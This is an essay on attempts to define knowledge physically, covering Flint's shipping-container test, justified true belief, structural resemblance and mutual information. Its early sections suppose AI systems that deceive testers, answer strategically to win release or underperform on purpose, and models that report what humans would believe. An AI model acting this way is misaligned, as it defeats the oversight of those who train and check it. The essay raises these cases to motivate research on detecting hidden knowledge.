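# Physical definitions of knowledge and the counterexamples to them

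## What it would mean for a physical thing to know something

A physical definition of knowledge is an attempt to say, purely in terms of matter and its arrangement, what it is for a thing to know something. In daily life, people find out what someone knows by asking. Brains, books, hard drives and trained neural networks are all physical objects, and if some of them hold knowledge while an ordinary stone does not, there ought to be a physical difference between them. Philosophers of mind, information theorists and physicists have proposed candidates for that difference, and AI safety researchers now have a practical reason to want such a definition.

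In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, independent researcher Alex Flint (2021) asks how someone could test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in one part of a closed shipping container, with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. The tester can measure anything but isn't told where an animal ends and the air begins, which lumps of matter are computers, or how the supposed knowledge is encoded. The part being tested is called the region, and everything else in the container is its environment.

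Flint asks the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and then about a list of numbers that changes at each step. In a container you might see a rat and infer the rest from what you know about rats, but the grid and the list contain nothing familiar. Flint asks about knowledge accumulating, while most people would ask whether it is there at all. The two questions are close, because if you can measure how much knowledge a region holds at each moment, accumulation is just a rise in that amount.

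### Why anyone would want such a test

Flint's working hypothesis is that nothing gains much power over its surroundings without knowledge of them. Humans gained their influence over the planet partly by learning how it works and passing on what they learned. Natural selection has, more slowly, built facts about the environment into genomes. If the hypothesis is right, a measure of knowledge would also give early warning of power.

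The warning would be useful in machine learning, where training is a large automatic search for a system that performs well, and the engineers who run the search understand relatively little about how the resulting system works inside. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that, without anyone intending it, builds up a sophisticated understanding of the people it lives with. An owner who discovered this might switch it off. In reply to a reader, Flint adds that finding some stored videos of people on the machine would be less worrying, even though the videos contain the raw data for the same understanding. Flint is interested in information in a form ready to be acted on, and concedes that this may stretch the ordinary use of the word "knowledge".

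Asking the machine what it knows is unreliable, because a system that had come to understand its own training could choose its answers to get itself released into the world. The reader Flint was answering had also suggested looking at what the system is willing to bet on. Flint agrees that this is a good measure where it is available, but a deceptive system might accept losses now to look stupid and benefit from that later. The test therefore has to examine the machine's internals.

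Later the same year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at the non-profit Alignment Research Center took up a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They describe eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows about events that its cameras and sensors miss, including tampering with the cameras. People cannot check such reports, so a model trained on human-graded answers may learn to give the answer a person would believe, which is not always the true one. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common method in practice is nevertheless some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

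Flint wants the definition to give necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge, so that it covers every case of knowledge and nothing else. It should apply to a region of space without presupposing any structure inside or outside that region. It may define "agent" and "computer" in physical terms, but it may not use them as basic terms. It should also imply that anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future accumulates knowledge. Flint does not ask for a practical detector, so the definition would be acceptable even if testing for knowledge with it were infeasible.

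The definition must not mention agents, because if you first have to decide whether the vacuum cleaner is an agent with beliefs, you have assumed much of what you wanted to find out. Flint also hopes that knowledge might explain agency. A ball rolling downhill, a computer converging on the square root of two and a team building a house all reach their end state despite small disturbances, but in Flint's view only the team does so by accumulating knowledge. That might be what separates agents from other things that reliably reach an end state, and a definition of knowledge that already mentioned agents could not show it.

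The requirement about influence makes knowledge necessary for power, but leaves open whether a thing with no power could know a great deal.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) sets out the analysis that most of the modern philosophical debate takes as its target. A subject S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing it. Truth is required because nobody can know something false, such as that eighty-four is a prime number. Belief is required because a person who has not accepted something hardly knows it. Justification rules out lucky guesses. A man who is certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

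The analysis is not hard to apply to a person, but it is nearly useless for the shipping container because every clause presupposes the thing in dispute. We would first have to say which lump of matter is S, which arrangement of its atoms is the belief that P, and what it would take for that arrangement to be justified. The analysis specifies what to add to a belief to turn it into knowledge, while Flint needs to know what makes a region of matter contain anything like a belief. The results also differ in kind, since "S knows that P" is either true or false for a given P, whereas several of the physical candidates yield a quantity, and it takes more work to say what that quantity is knowledge of.

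In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) ends the series of posts by objecting that philosophers dwell on what people mean by "know" and "believe", assume that there are subjects who have beliefs, and sometimes put more effort into mapping one another's positions than into studying knowledge itself. Flint admits to relying mainly on one encyclopedia article.

Some of this criticism is unfair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some analysts do mean to describe knowledge itself and not the word, much as a chemist finds out what a sample is made of. Others, the process reliabilists, tie justification to whether the process that formed a belief tends to produce true ones, which is a fact about a mechanism. Epistemologists also assess more than individual believers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) lists laboratories, whole peoples, theories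 and procedures among the things they assess. The criticism about subjects is mostly right, though, because we have already picked out a laboratory as an inquirer before we assess it, and nobody has done that for an unlabelled region of atoms.

### How the counterexamples work

A claim of the form "there is knowledge if and only if condition C holds" can fail in two ways. C is not sufficient if there is a possible case in which C holds without knowledge, and it is not necessary if there is a possible case of knowledge in which C does not hold. Such a case can be invented, because the definition is supposed to hold in every possible situation.

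The definition of knowledge as justified true belief faces counterexamples of both kinds. Around 770 CE the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and by luck find water under a rock. They believed there was water there, they had good reason to, and it was true, yet they don't seem to have known it. Edmund Gettier made cases of this sort famous in 1963. In 1966 Colin Radford described a case of the other kind. Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, because he once learned it and never forgot.

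Attempts to repair the definition have tended to meet new counterexamples. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses one repair, which adds the condition that the belief must not be inferred from anything false. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a perfect robot replica, but a real dog is hiding a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, justified and, arguably, not inferred from anything, yet he seems not to know it. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

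Physical definitions are also tested against counterexamples, most of which use one of four objects. Light falling on a rock leaves microscopic traces of the surroundings on its surface. A data recorder stores everything its sensors receive and does nothing further with it. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anybody uses the map. Most people want to say that the rock knows nothing and that the map held knowledge. They are less sure about the recorder and the thermostat.

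These judgments rest mostly on intuition, as Flint openly acknowledges. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, one of the posts in the series, Flint approves of a definition that ties knowledge to action because it matches the intuition that a go-kart that only records data ranks below one that plans its turns. Flint then rejects the same definition because it would be strange not to call the sunken map knowledge. A commenter replied that the two cases should be judged alike, since you could board the ship and see an accurate map, but you could equally retrieve the recorder and see accurate recordings. The commenter did allow that the cases differ in how much computation is needed to get from the record to a decision about which way to turn. Unless that difference matters, it is hard to accept both verdicts.

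It is also possible to reject the verdict that a counterexample relies on. One reader of Flint's opening post accepted that a rock knows about human affairs, since a long enough examination of it would reveal them. Another asked how knowledge could ever be absent in that case, and the answer was that a rock doesn't know a particular fact if nothing in the rock is related to it. Philosophers also dispute whether Albert really has knowledge without belief, some because they think he does have the belief and others because they think he lacks the knowledge. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, asks whether the standard intuitions about Gettier's cases are as justified as philosophers had long thought.

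This is not hopeless, partly because many cases are clear. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and write that, until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They add that every method they examined fails in cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knew. Such judgment is good enough to reject bad proposals, though probably not to choose between two good ones.

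Flint's other argument for counting the lost map as knowledge concerns the purpose of the definition, and it returns to the vacuum cleaner example. If the vacuum cleaner is modelling human psychology, its owner has reason to worry even if it has not yet used the model. This is a better argument than the appeal to what sounds strange, because it explains why we would want a definition to cover knowledge nobody has used.

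### Entropy and mutual information

Several candidate definitions need a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, which information theory provides. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the container. With only yes-or-no questions, the best plan is to halve the possibilities each time: is it in places 1 to 4, is it in 1 or 2, is it in 1? Three questions always find the object, and no other plan needs fewer on average. The entropy of the object's position is therefore 3 bits.

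In general, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state something is in, if you ask them as efficiently as possible. The number is lower when some states are likelier than others. If the object is in place 1 half the time and equally likely to be in any of the other seven places the rest of the time, the entropy is about 2.4 bits, because asking about place 1 first gives you the answer in one question half the time. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x and the sum runs over all the states.

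We can add a dial with eight positions to the example of eight equally likely places. If a mechanism always turns the dial to the number of the object's place, reading the dial saves you all three questions, and the mutual information between dial and object is 3 bits. If the dial shows only which half of the container the object is in, reading it saves one question, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the dial spins at random, the mutual information is zero.

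Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. For the accurate dial, only eight combinations of dial and object occur, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. For the random dial, all sixty-four combinations are equally likely, so it is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 bits.

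These numbers describe a range of possible cases, not a single snapshot. If the object is in place 5 and the dial points to 5, the dial may be following the object, or it may have jammed there years ago. To tell which, you have to know what the dial would have shown if the object had been elsewhere.

Mutual information does not depend, however, on which position of the dial goes with which place. A dial that always points three places too far round carries the same 3 bits as an accurate one, because anybody who had worked out the offset could correct for it. That suits Flint's problem, in which whoever opens the container does not have the code. But mutual information alone cannot distinguish a correct record from one that is wrong in a consistent way.

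## Resemblance between a map and its territory

A drawn map is easier to recognise as knowledge than a dial with an unknown code, because it looks like its territory. Under Flint's first candidate definition, which is based on this resemblance, knowledge accumulates in a region of a system if that region comes to look more like the whole system over time.

Suppose you look into the shipping container every hour and find a sheet of paper with marks on it in one corner. If the marks match the arrangement of the contents more closely each time, knowledge is accumulating in that corner. Drawings of the nearby coast on a sailing ship from a few hundred years ago would likewise show that something on board was gathering knowledge.

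### A test on a single snapshot

To make "looks like" measurable, Flint compares a satellite photograph of a coast with a printed map of the same stretch. With both in greyscale and one laid over the other, the brightness of the map at each point can be plotted against the brightness of the photograph. If the map is good, its brightness at a point helps predict the photograph's brightness there.

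Suppose half the photograph is dark sea and half is pale land, while the map prints sea in white and land in grey. White on the map always goes with dark in the photograph, and grey with pale. Only two of the four combinations occur, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit per pixel. With a map of an unrelated coast, all four combinations might occur equally often, and the mutual information would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

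The probabilities here come from the many pixels of one picture, so a single snapshot is enough, whereas in the dial example they came from all the places where the object might have been. A tester could replace the photograph with measurements of how much light the ground reflects, or compare one patch of cells in the Game of Life with the whole grid. In a military planning room, the tester could plot the positions of the figurines on the table against the coordinates of cities, people or buildings outside.

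The test needs somebody to line up the map and the photograph first. If you lay the map over the photograph upside down, most of the mutual information may disappear, even though the map is as good as before. This is a small problem for a paper map, since a tester can try every position, angle and scale.

### The map in the computer file

Flint's counterexample is the same map stored on a computer. The state of the memory still depends on the shape of the coast, but the memory chip would not be expected to line up with a photograph of the coast.

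A file might store each row of the map as the number of sea pixels before the land begins. A row with 40 pixels of sea is then stored as 40, or 101000 in binary. None of those six digits stands for a particular patch of sea or land. If the coast in that row were one pixel closer, the number would be 39, or 100111, and four of the six digits would change. Sliding and rotating these digits will not make them look like a shoreline.

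The file holds whatever knowledge the paper map held but fails the test, so visible resemblance is not necessary for knowledge. Flint concludes that no notion of resemblance defined on a single configuration of a system can give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for knowledge. The file alone doesn't prove this, because it might only show that comparing pixels is too narrow. A broader notion of resemblance could include the file, but it would work only if it didn't also include everything else.

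### Resemblance as shared structure

Philosophers had a broader notion of resemblance. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) distinguishes sharing properties from sharing relations. A mental image of an orange is not orange, so if images resemble things, it can't be by having the same colour. But two things can also share a pattern of relations among their parts. The psychologist Kenneth Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works in the same way in certain essential respects.

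The strict version of this idea is isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between two collections in which members of the first stand in a certain relation exactly when their partners in the second stand in a corresponding relation. You can map who knows whom in a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The drawing is isomorphic to the group in this respect, even though the dots needn't look like the people and being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

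The computer file now passes the test for resemblance, because one row stores a larger number than another exactly when the sea reaches further across the map in that row than in the other. The relation between the stored numbers matches a relation on the coast, even though no digit resembles a piece of the coast.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know nothing about the unperceived parts of the world except their structure. We can infer, for example, that the stimuli behind musical notes form a series corresponding to pitch, but not what those stimuli are like. Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves us knowing almost nothing, because any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are the right number of them.

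Three towns, Ashby, Barton and Corley, lie 10, 20 and 40 kilometres from a harbour. The relation "is nearer the harbour than" holds from Ashby to Barton, from Ashby to Corley and from Barton to Corley. Any three grains of sand, numbered 1, 2 and 3, can be matched with the towns in that order. We can then define a relation, "precedes", that holds from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, and between no other pairs. One grain precedes another exactly when its town is nearer the harbour than the other grain's town, so the matching is an isomorphism and the sand is a perfect map of the order of the towns.

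For any relation R among the towns and any one-to-one matching f from grains to towns, you can define a relation S among the grains so that S(x, y) holds if and only if R(f(x), f(y)) holds. S mirrors R by construction, so you don't need to measure anything about the sand. The rule works for exact distances too, and for a thousand towns if you have a thousand grains. It also works for the false ordering that puts Corley nearest the harbour, so the same sand is a perfect map of that ordering too. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, the consequence for Russell is that the only thing left to find out by observation is how many things there are.

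Shared structure is therefore not sufficient for knowledge. Knowledge also could not accumulate under this definition, because the correspondence exists from the start. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which corresponded, under some matching, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India had measured any of them. The argument that any object carries out any computation relies on a similar freedom to choose the matching.

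### Restricting the relations to natural ones

Newman anticipated the objection that "precedes" is not a real relation because I could have listed any pairs of grains and given the list a name. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. In his example, four events are labelled a, α, β and γ, and a fictitious relation joins a to each of the other three. "Has a label from a different alphabet" joins exactly the same pairs, but it isn't fictitious because it describes something about them. You can always produce relations like this once you can name things.

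The defender then has to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Russell could not make that distinction, because on his view we know nothing about relations in the unperceived world except which things they connect. Newman thought Russell would have to admit that we directly know at least one such relation, perhaps causal adjacency, and so give up the claim that we know only structure.

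Someone testing the shipping container is better off than Russell, because they can measure anything and so know more about the relations among the grains than which pairs each relation joins. They can reasonably count only physical relations, such as being heavier or further to the left. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, place a similar restriction on the thing that does the representing. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* gives an example of what this rules out, a thermometer whose liquid stands at 12 centimetres at 0 °C, 44 at 1 °C and 5 at 2 °C. The matching preserves structure if you invent an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, but the thermometer is useless. In a normal thermometer, the column gets physically taller as the temperature rises.

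This restriction helps only if something determines in advance which grain stands for which town. Otherwise, you can always let the lightest of three grains of different weights stand for Ashby, the next for Barton and the heaviest for Corley. If the pairing is fixed in advance, three random grains have a one in six chance of being in the right order by weight, and ten grains have a one in 3,628,800 chance. But a physical relation among the grains does not by itself determine which grain stands for which town.

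The restriction may also exclude too much. Shea points out that nothing in the sounds of "one", "two" and "three" puts them in numerical order, yet a child who has learned to recite them has a sequence to count with. Similarly, two rows of a map stored in a computer may be neighbours only because the machine fetches one after the other, wherever they are on the chip.

### Symmetry and tree rings

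A further difficulty is that resemblance is symmetric, while representation usually isn't. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's classic observation that a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke does not represent the painting. As the chart on the ship comes to look more like the cliffs, the cliffs also come to look more like the chart, so on Flint's first definition knowledge would be accumulating in the cliffs. Goodman adds that everything resembles itself perfectly but usually does not represent itself, and that cars from one assembly line are very alike but are not pictures of one another.

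Some philosophers respond by replacing isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser matching that can pair several things with one. This change is sensible anyway, because if the column in Maley's thermometer moves only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100, its 101 heights can't be matched one-to-one with a far larger number of temperatures. A homomorphism also needn't run in both directions. But as Morgan notes, things still match themselves, and loose matches are everywhere. For example, a map of the New York subway may share its structure with some group of neurons in your brain.

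Adding a causal condition improves on resemblance alone. The coast affected the chart and the chart did not affect the coast, so the relation has a direction, which resemblance lacks. The same causal history can also determine which mark corresponds to which headland, so the tester no longer chooses the pairing.

Tree rings satisfy all of this. The number of rings gives the tree's age, and their widths reflect which years were wet and which were dry. The order of the rings from the centre outwards is a physical relation, the year each ring grew determines what it is matched to, and the weather affected the rings but not the reverse. *Tree-ring semantics* (Rabern 2017) writes out a formal language for them. The pith at the centre stands for 0, each ring adds 1 to the number inside it, and the bark turns the total into the statement that the tree is that many years old. A cross-section with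 seven rings is then a true sentence exactly when the tree is seven years old.

Most people would still say that the tree doesn't know its age. A forester who counts the rings knows it, but the tree doesn't use the count. You could accept that the tree has knowledge, as one of Flint's readers did for the rock, but then the definition wouldn't distinguish an excellent natural record from a working map in somebody's head.

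### Structure that a system exploits

The other way to restrict the relations is to count only those that some system uses. Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that an isomorphism must be used, and therefore usable, before it can help determine what a state is about. For Shea, a correspondence is exploitable if the system's internal processing responds systematically to the relation among its own parts, and if the matching relation in the world matters to the tasks the system performs.

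The main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. While the rat is resting, these cells can fire in sequences that trace a route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. Because the links between cells mirror the distances between places, a rat that picks the shortest sequence gets a short route.

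Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. You could define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator is usually found, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use that relation, so Shea does not count it. The invented relation among the grains of sand fails for the same reason.

O'Brien gives a similar answer to Goodman. Representation involves a picture, its object and a user whose behaviour towards the object changes because of the picture. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends further as the temperature changes, so the bends have the same order as the temperatures. They also have the same order as many other series. The bends represent the temperature of the room's air because the thermostat turns on a furnace that heats that air, and the correspondence then determines which bend stands for which temperature.

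Use now explains much of what resemblance was supposed to explain. Any brain corresponds to its surroundings in countless ways, and what a system does with these correspondences decides which ones count. Morgan argues that, with causal and use conditions added, structural representations are no different from simple detectors. Temperature-sensitive neurons in a fruit fly become more or less active as the temperature varies, so their states mirror temperatures in the way a map mirrors terrain. Morgan also finds structural representations in plants, and denies that there is anything distinctively mental about them. Artiga (2023) defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task, and doubts that any interpretation of the concept can fill the theoretical role people have given it.

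I think this criticism is right about the definition but goes too far if it implies that the correspondence explains nothing. A rat can reach food from a new starting point because the links between its brain cells match the layout of the place, and a thermostat would not work if its strip warmed up without bending. The matching structure explains why using the map succeeds, even though it doesn't determine which of the many available structures is a map.

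The use condition excludes tree rings because the tree does nothing with them, but it may also exclude one of the standard cases, the map on the sunken ship. Shea's distinction between exploitable and exploited correspondences helps a little. A chart left in a drawer is not being exploited, but it is exploitable as long as there is a crew that could read it.

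## Mutual information between an object and its surroundings

Under Flint's second candidate definition, knowledge accumulates in a region if the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system rises over time. This requires neither resemblance nor use. A map in a computer file counts as readily as a map on paper, because mutual information does not depend on how the information is encoded. Nobody has to choose which grain of sand stands for which town, because mutual information is calculated from how often the states of the grains and the towns occur together. If the grains are independent of the towns, the mutual information is zero whichever pairing is chosen.

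### Many runs instead of one snapshot

The tester compares the complete state of the region with the complete state of its environment. Unlike a picture, which has many pixels to count, a snapshot contains only one of each state. The tester therefore has to set up or simulate the container many times, with the contents in different places, and count how often each state of the region occurs with each state of the environment.

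The definition works well for a computer that looks for an object with a camera and stores its location in memory. If the object is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, the entropy of its location is 4 bits. Before the search, the memory is blank in every run and the mutual information is zero. Once the computer has checked eight places, it has found the object in half of the runs, and in those runs the remaining entropy is zero. In the other half, eight places remain, so the remaining entropy is 3 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the mutual information is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits. By the end of the search, it is 4 bits.

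The tester can use the full physical state of the machine, so they don't need to know which part is the memory, or even that it is a computer. But this takes a huge number of runs, because a machine is practically never in the same atomic state twice. After 16 runs, one for each place, every recorded state would have occurred with exactly one place, which looks like a perfect 4-bit code. A bucket of water would give the same result. To find out whether the state really depends on the place, the tester has to keep going until states recur. This is acceptable only because Flint does not ask for a practical detector.

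The tester also has to decide what varies between runs. If the object is always somewhere in the first eight places, the finished search yields 3 bits, and if it is always in the same place, the search yields none. The computer works the same way in both cases. The contents of the container don't determine which variation to use. The object's location results from everything that happened earlier, so supposing it were elsewhere means choosing one of many possible alternative pasts.

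### The computer's case and the orbiting rock

Some of the light that bounces off the object misses the camera and lands on the computer's case, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. If the case starts each run in the same state, and each of the 16 possible locations leads to a different pattern of changes, the pattern determines the location. The mutual information between the case and the object's location is then 4 bits, the same as between the memory and the location.

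Flint makes the same point with a rock in orbit, which acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs from photons that bounce off the Earth. The case and the rock may even have more mutual information with their surroundings than the computer does, because the computer stores the location of one object, while the light that falls on them comes from everything in view.

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how much information of this kind scattered light carries about a grain of dust that is a thousandth of a millimetre across and has two possible positions. One microsecond of sunlight imprints the grain's location on the scattered photons about 100 million times, meaning you could divide the photons into that many batches and find nearly the whole bit in each. One second gives about 10¹⁴ batches, which *Quantum Theory of the Classical*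 (2022) describes as independently "knowing" where the grain is (quotation marks in the original).

Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, agrees that scattered photons carry many copies of information about objects, but points out that the calculations strictly apply to objects much smaller than a wavelength of light. The position of such an object affects only the phase of the light, and far too slightly for a human eye to detect. Strasberg concludes that mutual information does not show whether the information is relevant to anybody.

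How much of this a rock keeps is a further question. Some minerals keep a record of light. Defects in quartz and feldspar crystals trap electric charge while the grains lie buried, and daylight releases it. Geologists measure the charge to work out when a sediment was last exposed to daylight, as *The effect of the introduction of livestock on the erosion of alpine soils* explains. *Passive atomic-scale optical sensors for mapping light flux in ultra-small cavities* describes an experiment that used trapped electrons in rock to measure light. The experimenters filled the traps in four rock cores by exposing them to gamma radiation, then cut the cores in half and held the halves up to a millimetre apart to imitate cracks. They put the cores under artificial sunlight for up to 30 days and mapped how far the light had emptied the traps inside each crack.

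Records like these are about how much light fell where, which is far removed from human affairs. Finer imprints may not last. According to *The Telephone Theorem*, information about a message can only decrease as the message passes along a chain, and over a long chain the only information that survives is what each step conserves almost perfectly. A rock's atoms jostle one another and radiate heat into space, which carries away part of the imprint. But new light arrives all the time, so a rock can have plenty of imprints even if it doesn't keep each one for long. In any case, the counterexample requires only that a rock that keeps its imprints be possible.

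### Learning about oneself

A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. But the mutual information between the computer and itself is H(X) + H(X) − H(X,X), which equals the computer's entropy, H(X), because the pair has no more states than the computer alone. The mutual information is therefore at its maximum from the start, as it is for a rock and itself, and it changes only if the entropy does. That can happen for reasons unrelated to learning, for example if the computer warms up by a different amount in each run.

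The mutual information between a region and the whole system, including the region, doesn't measure how much the region reveals about its surroundings. Suppose the region has 4 bits of entropy and so does the rest of the system. If the two are independent, the whole has 8 bits, and learning the state of the region removes 4 of them. If the rest of the system is an exact copy of the region, the whole has only 4 bits, and learning the state of the region removes all 4. The mutual information is 4 bits in both cases, although the region reveals nothing about its surroundings in the first and everything in the second.

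One reader suggested that some part of the computer must be accumulating knowledge about the whole. This repair is reasonable, because the mutual information between the memory and the processor rises as the diagram takes shape, provided that the processor's design varies between runs. But a tester can divide a rock in the same way, and its two halves will have plenty of mutual information, since they formed together and are at about the same temperature. The repair therefore accounts for self-knowledge but does not resolve the first counterexample.

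### Accepting that the rock knows

One reader of Flint's opening post accepted that a rock knows about human affairs, because mutual information seemed basically the right definition of knowledge about the world. But the rock has this knowledge only as a quantum object. As an ordinary lump, it knows only roughly what it is made of and how it got its largest cracks.

This is consistent, but it makes knowledge relative to a level of description, and that must apply to people's knowledge too. At the quantum level, your skull has information about everyone who ever sat across from you on a train, including those you never noticed. The reply also doesn't help the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner tell a machine that knows about people from one that doesn't, because every vacuum cleaner ever built would know a great deal about them.

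The reader then proposed that knowledge is ready for action when it is in a simple enough form. Flint answered with the example of someone who carves the path of the moon into a piece of wood over many nights. The carving is very simple, but it doesn't equip anyone to act the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even one in a more complicated form, such as a PDF.

Another reader wanted to keep "really basic" definitions and build on them. In the most basic sense, an object knows about an event if the two have mutual information. A screw has similarly basic know-how, because it fits holes of the right size and goes further in when you turn it one way. An object learns if experience lets it reach some goal in more situations, and information is accessible to the object if it contributes to that learning. If something happens while you are asleep and only rearranges a few of your cells,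 you have information about the event but no access to it.

The difficulty, raised immediately in the discussion, is defining what counts as a goal. Without some restriction, a stone worn smooth by a river would count as getting better at the goal of rolling. A satisfactory definition of a goal might well distinguish the rock from the computer, but the distinction would then depend on that definition, and mutual information would be only one part of the account.

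### Measuring the rock less precisely

A commenter expected the information in the computer's case to vanish once the tester measures less precisely. Suppose the memory stores each bit as the presence or absence of 10,000 electrons, the case as the presence or absence of one, and the tester's instrument may miscount by 100. The tester can still read the memory but not the case. Someone else made a related point about starting conditions. Moving the ship a few atoms to the left would not have changed the map it produced, but moving the rock that far would have changed the imprint it received.

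This kind of robustness matters for any record that people or machines rely on, but many things that know nothing also have it. Footprints in concrete and tree rings, for example, survive rough measurement and small shifts. A rule against fine detail could also exclude a genuine map if an engineer stored it at one atom per bit. And the tester has to choose how rough the measurement should be, unless the region's own workings determine which differences matter, as they do in a digital computer.

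### Noise and the one-time pad

The computer's case had 4 bits only on the assumption that it started every run in the same state and that only the object's location varied. One reader questioned this by comparing the imprint to a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The sender combines each message bit A with a random key bit B to produce C = A XOR B, which is 0 if A and B are the same and 1 if they differ. If B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of A, then so is C, and you can learn nothing about A from C alone. If you also have B, you can recover A exactly.

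Now let A be the half of the container that the object is in, B everything else that affects the case, and C the imprint. The imprint carries no information about the object if B is completely uncertain, and the amount increases smoothly as B becomes more predictable. When A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information between C and A is 1 − H(B). It is 0 bits if B is 1 half the time, about 0.53 bits if B is 1 a tenth of the time, and 1 bit if B is always the same.

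*Quantum Darwinism in a hazy environment* (Zwolak, Quan and Zurek, 2009) reports much the same relation in a physical model where the particles around an object record information about it, and each can store one bit. If a particle already has entropy h, its capacity to store information about the object falls to roughly 1 − h, so a completely random particle stores nothing about it. With h at 0.8, an observer needs about five times as many particles to learn the same amount.

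Noise therefore weakens the counterexample without removing it. If each imprint has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a few dozen imprints are enough to identify A almost with certainty, and a rock in sunlight receives vastly more. Riedel and Zurek found that light arriving uniformly from all directions produces no redundant copies, but they call this case very unnatural. In *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, Riedel and Zurek (2011) add that spreading the light source over more of the sky reduces the production of copies but does not stop it.

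The encryption also hides nothing if the noise comes from the environment. Flint's definition concerns the region's information about its whole environment, and A and B together determine C, so C carries a full bit of information about the pair.

### Whether the amount is a fact about the observer

The reader who proposed the one-time pad accepted that someone more certain about the noise would see imprints as accumulating knowledge, as with photographic film. Two testers who know different amounts about the noise will calculate different amounts of information for the same rock, and both may be correct. If the probabilities express what a tester knows, mutual information depends partly on the tester, so it cannot be what makes something in a sealed container have knowledge.

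The probabilities can instead be the frequencies with which each kind of noise occurs in a set of runs. The mutual information is then as objective as the average height of a population, but it likewise depends on which set of runs you choose.

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) similarly holds that information is objective even though it depends on what the receiver already knows. In chess, for example, learning that a knight is not on one square tells you that it is on another if you already know that it had nowhere else to go. Dretske argues that this dependence doesn't make information subjective, because what the receiver already knows came from earlier information, to which the same definition applies. He admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in which conditions we treat as fixed. When we say that a gauge carries information,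 for instance, we ignore the possibility that its spring will suddenly go soft.

That is harmless for a gauge, because the people who use it broadly agree on what to ignore. An unlabelled region has no designated receiver and no agreed conditions, so the tester must supply them. Mutual information therefore depends on the receiver and conditions as well as on the region and its environment, though this need not make it subjective.

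### Which fact the region knows

Even with an agreed set of runs, the number of bits doesn't specify what the region's information is about. In the container with 16 places, one bit could be about whether the object is in the left or right half, or about whether its place number is odd or even. Dretske complains that communication theory deals with averages, and that there is no meaningful average of the news that your grandmother had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. A vacuum cleaner's thousand bits about a household might be about the furniture or about the people.

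The tester can calculate the mutual information between the vacuum cleaner and one thing at a time, such as whether its owner is at home. This identifies a subject but still not a proposition. Asking whether the owner is at home is the same as asking whether the owner is out, so the mutual information cannot show which of the two the machine takes to be true.

### Knowledge of mathematics

Flint concludes that a rise in mutual information is not sufficient for the accumulation of knowledge but does seem to be necessary. Mathematical knowledge makes it doubtful that a rise is necessary. The reader who defended the rock gave the example of not knowing what 384,384 × 20,201 was, then learning from a calculator that it is 7,764,941,184. The reader gained knowledge, but the product is the same in every possible run, so its entropy is zero and nothing can have mutual information with it.

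The reader's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The reader did not know whether it was true, false or impossible to settle from the standard axioms of mathematics. Anyone who learns the answer from a proof gains knowledge, although the answer is the same in every run. For abstract facts like these, the reader used a different definition instead, based on how something answers questions and what it would bet. Dretske avoids the problem by limiting his analysis of knowledge to facts that could have been otherwise.

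You could let the probabilities express ignorance and give each possible last digit of the product a probability of one tenth before the calculation. The mutual information is then positive, but nine of the ten digits are impossible, and the probabilities describe somebody's uncertainty rather than anything that varies in the world.

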